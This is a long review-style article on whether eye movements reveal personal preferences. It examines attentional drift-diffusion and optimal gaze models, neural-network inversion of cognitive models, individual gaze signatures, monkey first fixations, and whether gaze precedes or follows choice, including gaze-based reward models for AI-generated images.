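How much people liked a snack affected how they looked at it mainly when there were three snacks. They then spent clearly more time looking at snacks they had rated highly, and their first fixation lasted longer if it landed on one. After looking at two of the three, they were also more likely to go back to the first instead of looking at the third if they had rated the first highly. With only two snacks, ratings had a much smaller effect on total looking time and there was little sign that they affected the length of the first fixation.

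When people chose among three snacks, they were at first about as likely to look at the worst one as at the others, but this probability fell quickly. If liking a snack directly drew their gaze, they should have avoided the worst one from the start. The change over time suggests that gaze follows an estimate of each snack's value that people are still forming, so an observer inferring preferences should give later looks more weight.

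Callaway and colleagues' optimal model predicted better than the aDDM how fixation lengths changed during a trial and how the number of fixations depended on the difficulty of the choice. The aDDM did better on some other patterns, including how earlier looking time affects the next fixation. But the aDDM's simulations take their fixations from the recordings, so they were bound to reproduce some of what people did, whereas the optimal model generated every fixation. With two snacks, the optimal model too often chose after a single fixation, while people tended to look at both. It also made difficult three-snack choices last too long.

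### Why longer looks still favour a snack

People tend to choose what they have looked at longer. This needs explaining if people look only to find out how good the options are, because a longer look at an option should then be as likely to lower their opinion of it as to raise it. Callaway and colleagues offer two explanations, which can both be true.

One explanation applies only when there are three or more options. When a person's estimate of a snack's value happens to rise, they look at the snack more and are also more likely to choose it. Because the rise causes both, looking and choosing can be correlated even if looking doesn't affect the choice.

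The other depends on what people expect before they look. The snacks in the two-snack experiment had an average rating of about 3.5, but the best-fitting model started from an estimate of about 2.0. Suppose a shopper would rate two snacks 6 each, but starts from an estimate of 2 for both. On average, her estimate will rise to about 4 for the snack she looks at for 0.7 seconds, and to about 2.9 for the one she looks at for 0.2 seconds. She will probably choose the snack she looked at longer, although she likes both equally. Looking brought her estimate for that snack closer to her true rating without making her like it more, and she still underrates the other snack.

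Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021), in *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, reached a similar explanation with a different method. They considered only two options, which let them calculate the best policy almost exactly by working backwards from a time limit of six seconds. At each moment, the person can take either item, keep looking at the same one or switch to the other. The model also lets the person learn something about the item out of view, but in the version that best matched people's behaviour, 99.6% of the information came from the item in view. Simulated choosers did best when they could learn about both items equally, so this imbalance is a handicap, and looking back and forth is a way of coping with it.

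Jang and colleagues assumed that people start from an estimate of zero. For snacks that people like, the effect is the same as in the example above. For snacks they dislike, it reverses, because a longer look moves the estimate further below zero. Armel and colleagues had found this reversal in their experiment with Spam and baby food. The model also predicts that the link between looking time and choice should be weaker in long decisions, because the looking times even out, and stronger when both snacks are well liked, because their true values are further from the starting point. Both patterns appeared in Krajbich and colleagues' recordings, though the first was no longer significant once Jang and colleagues controlled for how much people liked the snacks.

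The aDDM produced much the same behaviour as this optimal model, so these data can't show that people discount what they aren't looking at rather than knowing less about it. The optimal model also didn't fit everything, since people's decision times fell linearly as the difference between the snacks grew, while the model's followed a curve. Zylberberg and colleagues have since found that recordings from several food-choice experiments conflict with both the aDDM and models of optimally directed gaze.

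A third account drops the low starting point. In Li and Ma (2021), *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, people start from the average of their own ratings, so looking is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. But they also dislike uncertainty, and the attraction of an item is

$$U = \mu - A\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the current estimate, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $A$ the strength of the dislike. Looking always reduces $\sigma$, which makes an item more attractive even if the estimate stays the same.

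Li and Ma fitted this model to the same 39 people's choices. It did better than the original aDDM but worse than a version in which the evidence needed for a choice shrinks over time. When they allowed different people to follow different models, they estimated that a fifth followed theirs, a quarter followed the original aDDM and just over half followed the revised version, though they don't regard such differences between people as established. Their model takes the fixations as given, so by itself it can't explain why someone looked where she did.

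### Working back from looks to ratings

Some earlier researchers inferred preferences from looking time without any model of why people look. Glaholt, Wu and Reingold (2009), in *Predicting preference from fixations*, asked people to pick the face they liked best from a grid of eight. Looking times correlated with people's choices and ratings. The researchers also ranked facial features by how long people had looked at them, and could use the ranking to predict which of two new combinations of features a person would prefer. This success is consistent with Callaway and colleagues' model, in which people look mostly at the leading candidates when there are more than two. Looking time provides much less information about preference when there are only two options.

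Another way to infer preferences from gaze is to simulate many choices with a model of looking, then compare how often each possible preference produces the observed gaze. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a shopper values two snacks similarly or very differently, and initially considers both equally likely. He simulates 1,000 choices for each case. The simulated shopper looks at both snacks in 900 of the choices where the values are close and in 450 of those where they are far apart. If the real shopper looks at both, the probability that the values are close is $900/(900 + 450)$, or about 67%.

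Real preferences can take any value, and a recording contains the order and length of many looks, so counting simulations that match it quickly becomes impractical. Callaway and colleagues had no formula for the probability of a sequence of fixations, so to fit their model they reduced each trial to the choice, the number of fixations, the total looking time and how that time was divided between the items. They then ran 50,000 simulations for every set of ratings. A neural network trained on simulated examples can instead estimate preferences directly from a new recording.

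Russek, Callaway and Griffiths (2023), in *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations*, applied this idea to choices between foods, in the most direct attempt so far to infer preferences from fixations. They published a journal article on the method, *Inverting Cognitive Models With Neural Networks to Infer Preferences From Fixations* (2024), the following year. They started from a practical problem. A neural network could learn the link between gaze and preference from human recordings alone, but it would need far more of them than researchers usually have. A cognitive model can generate as many artificial ones as they like. The method has three stages:

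1. Give a simulated person a set of preferences, let the cognitive model generate the fixations that would follow from them, and repeat this many times.
2. Train a neural network on these pairs to work backwards, from the fixations to the preferences that produced them.
3. Use the limited human data to adapt the pretrained network, so that it predicts the ratings people reported from their real fixations.

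The network recovered the preferences behind simulated fixations. This shows that fixations contain usable information about preferences, provided that people's gaze follows the model. The test on real fixations is more demanding because the network's predictions are compared with people's own ratings rather than values the researchers set. Pretraining on simulated data helped there too.

Russek and colleagues call the method a "slight improvement" over inferring preferences from choices alone. The improvement may be small because a choice already reveals which option the person ranked first. With two options, the best place to look depends on how uncertain she is and hardly at all on which option is ahead, so her gaze mostly adds information about how close the decision was. With three or more options, gaze could also help separate the runner-up from the rest, which a single choice can't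 do.

The method has a clearer advantage before a person chooses, when an observer who relies on choices has no evidence about that decision. Russek and colleagues' network could already predict preferences at that point. The technology they have in mind would help people make decisions, and it would be more useful if it could help while someone was still deciding. The general approach does not require gaze data. Sokratous, Fitch and Kvam's *How to ask twenty questions and win* combines neural networks, simulation and cognitive modelling in a similar way to assess people's preferences from the prices they say they would pay.

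### What the observer has to get right

A network trained on simulations learns how the simulated people direct their gaze, and it will misread anyone who directs theirs differently. Adapting it to human recordings can correct some of this, but only for people and situations like those in the recordings. In the example with two snacks, the observer treated a look at both as a sign that they were close in value. But real people tend to look at both more often than Callaway and colleagues' model predicts. If the shopper always checks both snacks out of habit, her second look is equally likely in either case, so it provides no evidence and the observer's probability should be 50%, not 67%.

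People's habits also differ. The main version of the model uses one switching cost for everyone, but *Preference elicitation reveals stable individual differences in costs of saccadic eye movements* reports lasting differences between people in the cost of moving their eyes. Someone with a high cost will make fewer, longer looks. An observer who assumed the average cost could mistake her reluctance to look back at the other snack for a lack of interest in it.

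An error about what people expected beforehand can be more serious, because it can reverse what a long look implies about preference. Li and Ma describe a choice between two items that are both worth 3. Suppose the shopper's starting belief about each item has a standard deviation of 2, that looking at one item for a while halves the variance, and that $A$ is 1. If her starting estimate for both is 0, her estimate of the item she looked at rises to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and its attraction is 0.1. The other item's attraction is −2, so she prefers the one she looked at. If her starting estimate is 6, her estimate of the item she looked at drops to 4.5 and its attraction is 3.1, while the other item's is 4, so she prefers the one she ignored. An observer who assumed the wrong starting estimate would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which item her looking favoured.

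The observer also has to know what the options are. In the laboratory, every option is on the screen and the person must choose one. A shopper in front of a shelf can leave without buying anything, or compare the chocolate with a cake she has at home. If she is comparing it with the cake, she might look at the chocolate for a long time because the two are close in value, even though she can't look at the cake. An observer who knew only about the shelf would assume she was comparing the chocolate with the nuts, and would misjudge how much she likes both. The number of options also matters, because extra looking time is a sign of liking when people choose among three snacks but barely a sign of it when they choose between two.

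The model also assumes that people think about whatever they are looking at. A shopper recognises a familiar chocolate bar almost at once, so the readings she gathers over the next second can't come mainly from the packet. Callaway and colleagues suggest that she generates them herself, by remembering or imagining how the snack tastes. If she looks at the chocolate while thinking about the nuts, an observer will attribute the information to the wrong snack.

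Finally, their model leaves out salience, and they expect that adding it would improve the predictions. Without it, an observer who inverts the model has to explain every look by what the shopper believed about the snacks. If a red wrapper keeps drawing her eyes to the chocolate, he will conclude that she was unsure about it or seriously considering it, even if she never considered buying it.

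## Does gaze show personal preference once the scene itself is accounted for?

An observer can learn a shopper's tastes from her gaze only if she looks at the shelf differently from other shoppers and the difference depends on what she likes. Researchers can test these two conditions separately.

To find out whether gaze is personal at all, they can build a model that predicts each fixation from the picture, then tell it who is looking and see whether its predictions for new pictures improve. To find out whether the differences between people have to do with preference, researchers need a separate measure of what each person values, such as her ratings. A simple version of this test is the regression

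$$L_{ij} = a + b\,\bar{L}_j + c\,(R_{ij} - \bar{R}_j),$$

where $L_{ij}$ is the share of time that person $i$ spends looking at item $j$, $R_{ij}$ is her rating of it, and the bars mark other people's averages. The term with $b$ absorbs salience, position and shared meaning, because these affect everyone. The coefficient $c$ measures the effect of personal taste. If shoppers spend 40% of their time on the chocolate on average, and those who rate it two points above average spend 44%, then $c$ is two percentage points of looking time per rating point. If $c$ is zero, looking time says nothing about how one shopper's tastes differ from another's.

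### What a viewer's identity adds

Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer tested the effect of viewer identity with *DeepGaze3.5-VL*. They used the MIT1003 photographs, which 15 people had viewed for three seconds each, and added an anonymous code for the viewer to the model's instructions. In 10% of the training examples they replaced the code with a marker for an unknown viewer, so that the same model could make predictions with or without the viewer's identity. Including the viewer's code improved predictions by 0.09 bits per fixation, the gain of about 5% mentioned earlier.

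That percentage is a share of the model's total advantage over a map of the centre bias. For each fixation, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model and the map gave to the place where the person looked, then average the logarithms:

$$\text{information gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{centre}}(x_i)}$$

A gain of one bit doubles the probability, so a gain of 0.09 bits multiplies it by $2^{0.09}$, or about 1.06. If the model gave a region a 10% chance of being fixated next without information about the viewer, it would typically give that region 10.6% with that information.

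These small gains can add up, so a few minutes of gaze data might provide a good deal of information about who is looking, even though a single fixation provides almost none. Over a scanpath of eight fixations, the gains total 0.72 bits, which makes the whole scanpath about 1.6 times as probable. Picking one viewer out of 15 takes $\log_2 15 = 3.9$ bits, so at this rate an observer would need at least 43 fixations, or five or six photographs.

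The figure of 0.09 bits may also understate how personal gaze is. The model's input already includes the viewer's earlier fixations in the current photograph, so if she has fixated two faces, it can predict a third without information about who she is. The benefit of identifying the viewer also depends on the picture. When a photograph had one dominant object, the predictions for different viewers were nearly identical. They differed more at later fixations than at early ones, and most in cluttered scenes, which would include supermarket shelves.

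Even so, knowing a viewer's task improves gaze prediction far more than knowing who the viewer is. On one set of photographs, the model scored 2.15 bits when people looked freely, and a version given the search target scored 3.27 bits when people were searching. This 1.12-bit difference is about twelve times the gain from knowing the viewer's identity, although the comparison is rough because the recordings and centre maps differed. Nearly all of the improvement came from photographs that contained the target. On photographs without it, the score was 2.29 bits, close to the score for free viewing.

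### Faces, food and text

A gain of 5% seems hard to reconcile with evidence that people differ a great deal. In *Individual differences in visual salience vary along semantic dimensions*, de Haas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2019) measured how often people fixated different kinds of things in everyday scenes. The tendency to look at faces, text, food, moving objects and objects that someone was touching varied up to two- or threefold between people, from the first eye movement. According to the news service Inside Science, the share of eye movements that went to faces ranged from 17% to 43%. De Haas and colleagues found the same differences in samples from three countries, and concluded that salience depends on the observer as well as the image.

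The two results are compatible, because even a large difference in habit carries little information about any one fixation. Suppose a model assumes that everyone directs 30% of their fixations to faces. For the viewer at 43%, learning the true figure would gain

$$0.43 \log_2 \frac{0.43}{0.30} + 0.57 \log_2 \frac{0.57}{0.70} \approx 0.05 \text{ bits}$$

per fixation. For the viewer at 17% it would gain about 0.06 bits. Both are at the extremes, and a typical viewer's gain would be smaller.

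These habits aren't necessarily preferences. *Protracted development of gaze behaviour* reports that the share of gaze directed at text keeps rising until people are in their twenties, long after they have learned to read, and suggests that reading experience may explain the increase. An adult may look at every sign in a street because she has spent years reading, even if she doesn't care what the signs say.

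### Sixteen seconds in a panoramic scene

Personal interests may also need more than three seconds to show. In *Conceptual priorities shape individual gaze patterns during naturalistic visual attention*, Haskins, Packard and Robertson (2026) gave people 16 seconds per scene. Sixty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets with built-in eye trackers explored 100 panoramic scenes, including a car repair shop, a public swimming pool and an airport, and could turn their heads and bodies freely. An earlier conference paper with the same title (Haskins, Packard and Robertson, 2025) reports that they were told to "look around each scene naturally, like you would in daily life".

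The researchers divided each scene into small tiles, and online raters described every tile in a fixed format: what the object was, how it related to its surroundings, and what it might be for. One tile, for example, showed a hat that was on a woman's head and could be keeping the sun out of her eyes. The researchers then predicted how much each person would look at each tile from three kinds of information:

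- the tile's position in the scene
- its visual features, taken from a network trained on images
- its concepts, taken from a language model that received the written description but never the picture.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's gaze and tested it on a scene left out of training. With all three kinds of information, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.22 with that person's actual gaze. Much of this correlation came from tendencies everyone shared, so the researchers removed whatever the average viewer's gaze could predict. They then compared each person's own model with models trained on other people.

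| Information in the model | Correlation with own model | Correlation with other people's models |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Visual features | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Concepts | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With all three kinds of information, nearly every participant's own model did better than other people's, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is also very small, since a correlation of 0.04 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in where a person looked. This may be partly due to noise. A person makes only about 50 fixations in 16 seconds, spread over a whole panorama, and even a perfect description of their interests would fit so few fixations poorly.

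The differences between people lasted. Seven to nine days later, 29 of the participants came back and explored 40 new scenes. For the 26 with usable data, each person's original model still predicted their gaze better than other people's models did, at 0.03 compared with 0.02. Tiredness or mood on the first day is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences.

The drivers of gaze changed as people explored. Position mattered most at the start, when people tended to look near the horizon, and visual features became important soon afterwards. From six seconds on, concepts were better than position at telling people apart, and from eight seconds they were better than visual features too. *Your Gaze Has a Signature* (2026), Dartmouth's announcement, describes these as three stages, with meaning arriving after about eight seconds, but in the paper, concepts contribute from early on and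 their influence grows. That fits the earlier finding that meaning guides even the first fixation on a scene, because those studies measured meaning that viewers share. The part that differs from person to person seems to take time to appear, so a two-second glance at a shelf may not reveal much of it.

Richer descriptions improved the predictions, which supports the claim that concepts matter and not just objects. But the gain was again tiny, from a correlation with gaze of 0.188 for models given only the object's name to 0.190 for models given the full description. Shuffling the final part of the descriptions between tiles made the predictions worse than using the name alone.

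### Is a stable interest a preference?

Haskins and colleagues illustrate their results with one participant who looked unusually often at things related to writing, such as keyboards and notepads, and at interior decoration, such as mouldings and kitchen backsplashes. They present this as a source of hypotheses, not a test. The participant might love interior design, work as a plasterer, or be unhappy with her own kitchen.

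NEPM's *Your gaze is as unique as a fingerprint, says Dartmouth study* goes further than the paper it covers, saying that a patriotic person is more likely to notice the national flag in a corner of the room. This may be true, but the paper reports no comparison between gaze and patriotism. It warns against treating these gaze priorities as direct measures of preferences, beliefs or values, since experience and expectations could also produce them.

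Someone who looks at the dog in every scene may love dogs or fear them. Her gaze suggests that dogs have a large weight in her reward function, but it doesn't show whether that weight is positive or negative. It could still help an algorithm decide what to ask her about.

### Salience and value in a choice of food

Other researchers have used value directly to predict gaze. In *Simultaneous modeling of visual saliency and value computation improves predictions of economic choice*, Towal, Mormann and Koch (2013) asked people to pick one food from a crowded display by moving their eyes. They modelled where people looked with a drift-diffusion process for each food, and compared four versions of the model. The evidence for looking at a food came from salience alone, value alone, their sum, or their product.

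The versions with both salience and value did significantly better than those with only one. The best weights were about one-third for salience and two-thirds for value. If both are on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model adds them, a brightly wrapped chocolate bar with a salience of 9 and a value of 4 has a pull of $\frac{1}{3} \times 9 + \frac{2}{3} \times 4 \approx 5.7$. A bag of nuts with a salience of 3 and a value of 7 has the same pull, because the chocolate's six-point lead in salience offsets its three-point deficit in value.

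In a second part of the model, value alone drives the choice of food, but gaze modulates the process. Salience therefore affects the choice only by changing where the person looks. The combined model explained fixations and choices at least as well as earlier models did.

This is much better evidence of preference than an improvement in prediction from knowing who the viewer is, because value is part of the prediction. It also suggests that an observer who knows how salient each food is could correct for salience. But the correction may not carry over to other settings. Schütz, Trommershäuser and Gegenfurtner found in *Dynamic integration of information about salience and value for saccadic eye movements* that the relative weights of salience and value change from one eye movement to the next. The people in Towal and colleagues' experiment also had to choose a food, so looking at the better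 ones was part of the task.

### Where monkeys look first

In *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019) raise another problem with that experiment. Participants viewed four foods for a fixed two seconds and made more than five fixations on average, so they had time to look at everything. Value may only have made them look longer at an item or return to it. Researchers need to examine the first fixation to find out whether value attracts the eyes before a person has looked directly at an item.

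Cavanagh and colleagues did this with two monkeys, which made more than 21,000 choices between pairs of pictures. Each picture stood for a particular size or probability of reward. The monkeys could look wherever they liked and chose with a joystick. They had seen some of the pictures more than 100 times each before testing and had learned the others that day, in ten trials each.

One monkey typically made its first fixation 137 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, and the other after 169 milliseconds. That fixation usually went to the more valuable picture, so the monkeys must have judged the pictures with their peripheral vision. The value of the second picture also affected what they did before looking at it. When it was high, they spent less time on the first and were more likely to look at both.

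The effect was much stronger for the familiar pictures. For pictures learned that day, first fixations were almost random at first, although the monkeys were already choosing accurately. Value began to guide their eyes after they had experienced each picture about 20 times. Judged only by those early first looks, the monkeys would have seemed to have no preference. When one picture was familiar and the other new, the monkeys tended to look at the new one first but didn't choose it more often, so their first looks could have been mistaken for a preference.

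This dependence on training limits what the result implies for people. A shopper may have seen her favourite chocolate hundreds of times, and Cavanagh and colleagues think a similar process could guide her eyes. It is less likely to help with a new brand, or with anything else she has to examine before she can judge it. Human experiments have mostly used large sets of items that participants had rarely seen, which may be why value did not affect the first look in several of them, including Krajbich and colleagues' snack experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that the first fixation did not predict which of two newly generated AI images people would prefer. Long training may also create a habit. Cavanagh and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures that had once earned a reward continued to attract fixations after the reward stopped.

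The monkeys' values were not personal either, because the experimenters decided how much reward each picture stood for, and any monkey would want more. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, came closer to testing personal taste by giving two monkeys options that differed in both the sweetness of a drink and the probability of getting it. When one option was better in both respects, the monkeys looked at it first in 76.5% and 68.5% of trials. Across all trials, including those where they had to trade sweetness against probability, they looked first at the option they later chose only 62.2% and 52.7% of the time, and the second figure is close to chance. The first look was a weaker guide when the monkeys had to make trade-offs, which is where individual taste matters most.

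### Liking with nothing to choose

In all of these value experiments, people had to choose, so they had a reason to look at good options. *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* found that when people's choices differed from their aesthetic ratings, looking time matched the choice and not the rating. An observer can learn preferences from ordinary looking only if liking affects gaze even when there is nothing to decide.

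The cleanest test would let people look freely and collect their ratings separately. In *Enhanced Associations With Actions of the Artist Influence Gaze Behaviour*, a study of how an artist's technique affects viewers, participants viewed pairs of images for five seconds with no task and rated how pleasing each image was, some before the viewing and some after it. The order matters because looking may itself increase liking, which *Evaluative Processing of Food Images* describes as the dominant hypothesis in this field. Ratings taken only afterwards could therefore reflect the effect of looking rather than a preference that guided it.

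Much of the research that links gaze to liking concerns what people like in general rather than personal preference. *Investigating Natural Image Pleasantness Recognition using Deep Features and Eye Tracking* (2017) describes systems that combine several viewers' eye movements to label an image as pleasant or unpleasant for people in general. *Phases of aesthetic judgment in art perception* compared gaze over 30 seconds on six artworks with high ratings and six with low ones. Results like these can show that people look differently at popular pictures. In the regression at the start of this section, that difference is part of the $b$ term and is not evidence about $c$.

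Some studies of individual viewers have found a link between gaze and preference. *Familiarity and Novelty in Aesthetic Preference* cites one in which people looked more often and for longer at the abstract patterns they preferred, and another in which they fixated for longer on the Mondrian paintings they preferred. It concludes that gaze predicts aesthetic preference, particularly for abstract paintings. But participants in its own experiment were judging the paintings while they looked at them, so their gaze may have reflected the effort of forming a judgement.

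*Reassessing the curvature effect in tables and chairs* found no such link for furniture. Neither the number of fixations nor their average length predicted how much people liked a table or chair, and both estimates were slightly negative. The analysis was exploratory and came from a study of curved and angular shapes, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one that separated one viewer from another in the Dartmouth scenes.

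## Does gaze come before the choice or after it, and does it follow liking or the task?

In most experiments that link gaze to personal taste, people had to choose something and press a key to report it. A participant may settle on a chocolate bar half a second before she presses the key, and spend that half-second looking at it. Her gaze would then predict her choice very well, but an observer who already knew the choice would learn nothing new from it. Also, if people look longest at whatever the task requires them to pick, their gaze indicates liking only when the task is to pick something they like.

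### Two tests of the aDDM

In the attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM), people discount the option they aren't looking at, so gaze influences a choice while they are still making it. Zylberberg and colleagues tested two predictions that follow from this.

People tend to choose the item they looked at last, and the aDDM predicts that this tendency will be stronger when they like both items, because the model discounts the item they aren't looking at by a percentage of its value. With $\theta = 0.3$, looking at one of two snacks rated 2 moves the decision towards it at a rate proportional to $2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 1.4$. For two snacks rated 8, the rate is proportional to $8 - 0.3 \times 8 = 5.6$, which is four times as high.

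The other prediction is that the gap in looking time between the chosen and the rejected snack is larger for inconsistent choices, in which a person takes the snack she rated lower. According to the aDDM, she is most likely to do this when she has looked mainly at that snack. Suppose a shopper rates two snacks 8 and 3. She looks at the better one 70% of the time on half of her visits, and 30% of the time on the other half. With the fitted values used earlier, she takes the worse snack on about 1% of the first group of visits and 15% of the second. On average, she then looks at the snack she takes 68% of the time when her choice is inconsistent, but only 52% when it is consistent.

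Zylberberg and colleagues checked both predictions against recordings from six earlier experiments. In each one, hungry people had rated snacks or bid money for them, and then chosen between pairs. In the four datasets that included where people looked last, their tendency to choose the item they looked at last either did not change significantly with the overall value of the pair or weakened as the value rose. The second prediction failed in all six experiments. People looked longer at the snack they chose than at the other one, but the difference in looking time did not vary significantly between consistent and inconsistent choices.

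Inaccurate ratings could be part of the explanation. If someone's ratings don't quite match her tastes, some choices that look inconsistent are really consistent, which would make the difference between the two kinds of choice look smaller. Zylberberg and colleagues tried a version of the aDDM in which the values behind each choice varied randomly around the ratings, but it fitted no better than a version they had already rejected. They also acknowledge that a person may think about saltiness in one choice and calories in the next, which a single rating can't capture.

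### When the eyes follow the decision

Zylberberg and colleagues then built a model in which gaze has no effect on the choice. A shopper choosing between two snacks would go through these steps:

1. She gathers noisy evidence at a rate that depends only on the difference between her ratings, wherever she looks.
2. When the evidence reaches a bound, she silently commits to one snack.
3. Her eyes move to that snack after a delay of 0.35 seconds on average, and stay there. If she is already looking at it, they don't move.
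4. Her finger presses the key after a separate delay, which is usually longer.

This is enough to produce a gaze cascade. At the moment of commitment, she is equally likely to be looking at either snack. Suppose her eyes have time to respond before the key press in 60% of her choices. At the key press, she is then looking at the chosen snack in all of those and in half of the rest, or $0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 80\%$ of choices. Her gaze jumps once in a single choice, but the average over many choices rises smoothly because the jumps come at different times.

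The researchers fitted the model to the choices and response times of the 39 students in Krajbich and colleagues' snack experiment, without using the gaze recordings. Its simulations reproduced the cascade and the tendency to choose the last item looked at. They also reproduced the two results that contradict the aDDM, because in the model, where the eyes go after commitment doesn't depend on how good the snacks are or whether the choice fits the ratings.

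The model also predicts that gaze should continue to shift towards the chosen snack after the key press, because people sometimes press the key before their eyes move to that snack. In the recordings, most students did look at the chosen snack more in the 200 milliseconds after the key press than in the 200 milliseconds before it. If gaze mattered only while people were deciding, this shift would need a separate explanation. One possibility is that the rejected snack typically disappeared from the screen as soon as the person responded, which may have encouraged people to look at the chosen one. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with the chosen snack disappearing instead.

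The model also has weaknesses. The researchers set the eye-movement delay to 0.35 seconds so that the simulated effects would be about the right size, but monkeys trained to report a decision with their eyes take only about 0.1 seconds. Varying the delay changed the size of the effects but not the overall pattern. The model must also assume that the evidence is noisier for more valuable items to explain why people choose faster between two snacks they like a lot. In the aDDM, the faster choices follow from the discount.

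### Signs that gaze matters earlier

Looking time predicts choices better than it would if gaze only followed the decision. In the students' recordings, the probability of choosing a snack rose more steeply with extra looking time than it did in the simulations.

The first look is more informative, because it usually ends well before the decision. When students made two or three looks in total, they were more likely to choose the snack they saw first if they had looked at it longer during that first look, even after the researchers controlled for the ratings. The model predicts no such effect once a person has looked at the other snack. But the effect was modest, and it was absent when students made four or five looks.

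In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026) slowed decisions down enough to separate early looks from late ones. Twenty people chose between two lotteries with snacks as prizes. They learned what each lottery offered from a series of random draws, shown one pair every four to eight seconds, and could choose at any time. On average, they saw about six pairs per choice.

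People tended to choose the lottery whose draws they had looked at longer, after controlling for how much they liked the snacks they saw. If two lotteries otherwise seemed equally good, someone who spent 60% of her looking time on one would choose it about 58% of the time. The effect was almost identical when the researchers ignored the last pair of draws (a coefficient of 1.636, compared with 1.642 when they included it), so a final glance at the chosen option can't explain it. However, the researchers didn't control where people looked, so some participants may have looked more at a lottery they already favoured.

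Zylberberg and colleagues combined the two accounts, so that gaze affected the decision as in the aDDM and then moved to the chosen snack. The combined model accounted for the last look better, but it still wrongly predicted a larger gap in looking time for inconsistent choices. Two models of optimal looking also made wrong predictions. Callaway and colleagues' model made both of the aDDM's wrong predictions. Jang and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that people who took about 1.5 seconds would tend to choose the snack they had looked at less.

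None of the models that Zylberberg and colleagues tested fits all the data. They conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects both the decision process and its aftermath. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study, go a little further in their assessment, writing that the link between gaze and choice seems to form "largely after rather than before" the internal choice.

Gaze may both influence a choice and follow it, which would help explain why experiments that control gaze find smaller effects than the aDDM predicts. With $\theta = 0.3$, the model predicts that a person who spends three-quarters of her time looking at one of two snacks, both rated 5, will choose it about 85% of the time. When Shimojo and colleagues and Armel and colleagues showed one item three times as long as the other, people chose it only about 54% to 59% of the time. If part of the natural link between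 gaze and choice comes from looks after the decision, a model that attributes the whole link to the influence of gaze will overestimate that influence.

### Late looks at AI-generated images

These results change how we should interpret the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues on pairs of AI-generated images. Participants received no criteria for judging the images and took 11 seconds on average to choose. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the choice from 23 gaze features and tested it on participants left out of the training data.

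| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Location of the first fixation | About 50% (chance) |
| Location of the last fixation | 76% |
| All gaze features | 75.1% |
| All gaze features except the location of the last fixation | 67.6% |

The last fixation alone predicted the choice as well as it did when combined with all the other features. We would expect this if many participants had already decided and were looking at the image they were about to select.

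Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 67.6% as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. But they removed only the location of the last fixation. Its duration still counted towards the total viewing time for each image, so the remaining features contained some of the same information.

By a rough calculation, the cascade alone could account for the whole difference in looking time between the two images. On average, participants looked at the chosen image only 0.17 seconds longer than at the other. Over the last second, the chosen image's share of gaze rose from about 50% to about 80%. If it rose steadily and participants looked only at the images during that second, the chosen image would have received an average of 65% of the time and the other 35%, a difference of 0.30 seconds. Participants also made about one more fixation on the chosen image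 (10.7 compared with 9.7), which a longer final look could produce as well. To find out whether the earlier gaze predicts anything, researchers would have to discard the whole last look, or the last second or two.

Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it premature to train a reward model on gaze alone, because the accuracy is modest and the gaze cascade starts so late that it offers little advantage over asking people what they prefer.

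### Switching as a sign of doubt

Gaze could still help judge how confident people were, since frequent switching between the images was a sign of low confidence. The number of switches predicted confidence best by itself, with 66% accuracy, and adding all the other gaze features reduced accuracy to 62%.

Looks made after the decision probably don't explain the link between switching and confidence, because someone who has committed to an image should stop going back and forth. Longer trials don't explain it either, since participants also made more switches per second when confidence was low. The cascade was much the same at every level of confidence. Just before the key press, participants were looking at the chosen image 78% of the time when confidence was low and 82% to 84% of the time when it was higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

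Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) found the same link between frequent switching and low confidence when people chose between snacks and when they compared the number of dots in two circles (*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*). Their analysis accounted for response time and the difference between the options.

Confidence matters for reward learning because it indicates whether a person would give the same answer again. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* that people were more likely to change their minds about a repeated choice if they had been less confident the first time. A reward model that gives low-confidence choices full weight would learn from answers that the person might soon reverse.

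But switching predicted confidence only moderately better than guessing. Response time is easier to record and contains some of the same information. *The relationship between confidence and gaze-at-nothing oculomotor dynamics during decision-making* reports that people were less confident after slower decisions in three of four experiments. Developers can also ask people how confident they are, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, which takes one more key press.

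In other tasks, gaze after a choice may contain information about confidence, even if it played no part in making the choice. In *Post-Decision Gaze Reflects Implicit Confidence in Decisions*, 115 people in virtual reality decided where a target would appear next. Afterwards, they tended to look towards the place they had chosen, and how closely their gaze matched the decision varied with how probable that decision was.

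### Picking out the worse snack

When people choose what they like best, the option they like and the option they select are the same. Sepulveda and colleagues separated the two by changing what people were asked to select. Thirty-one hungry people first bid money for snacks to show how much they valued each. In some blocks of choices they then selected the snack they would rather eat, and in others the snack they would rather not eat. Both tasks required the same information, since rejecting one of two snacks amounts to choosing the other.

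People looked longer at the better snack in blocks where they chose what to eat, and at the worse one in blocks where they chose what to avoid. Liking alone would have drawn their gaze to the better snack in both. Similarly, another 32 people looked longer at whichever circle they had to find, whether it was the one with more dots or the one with fewer.

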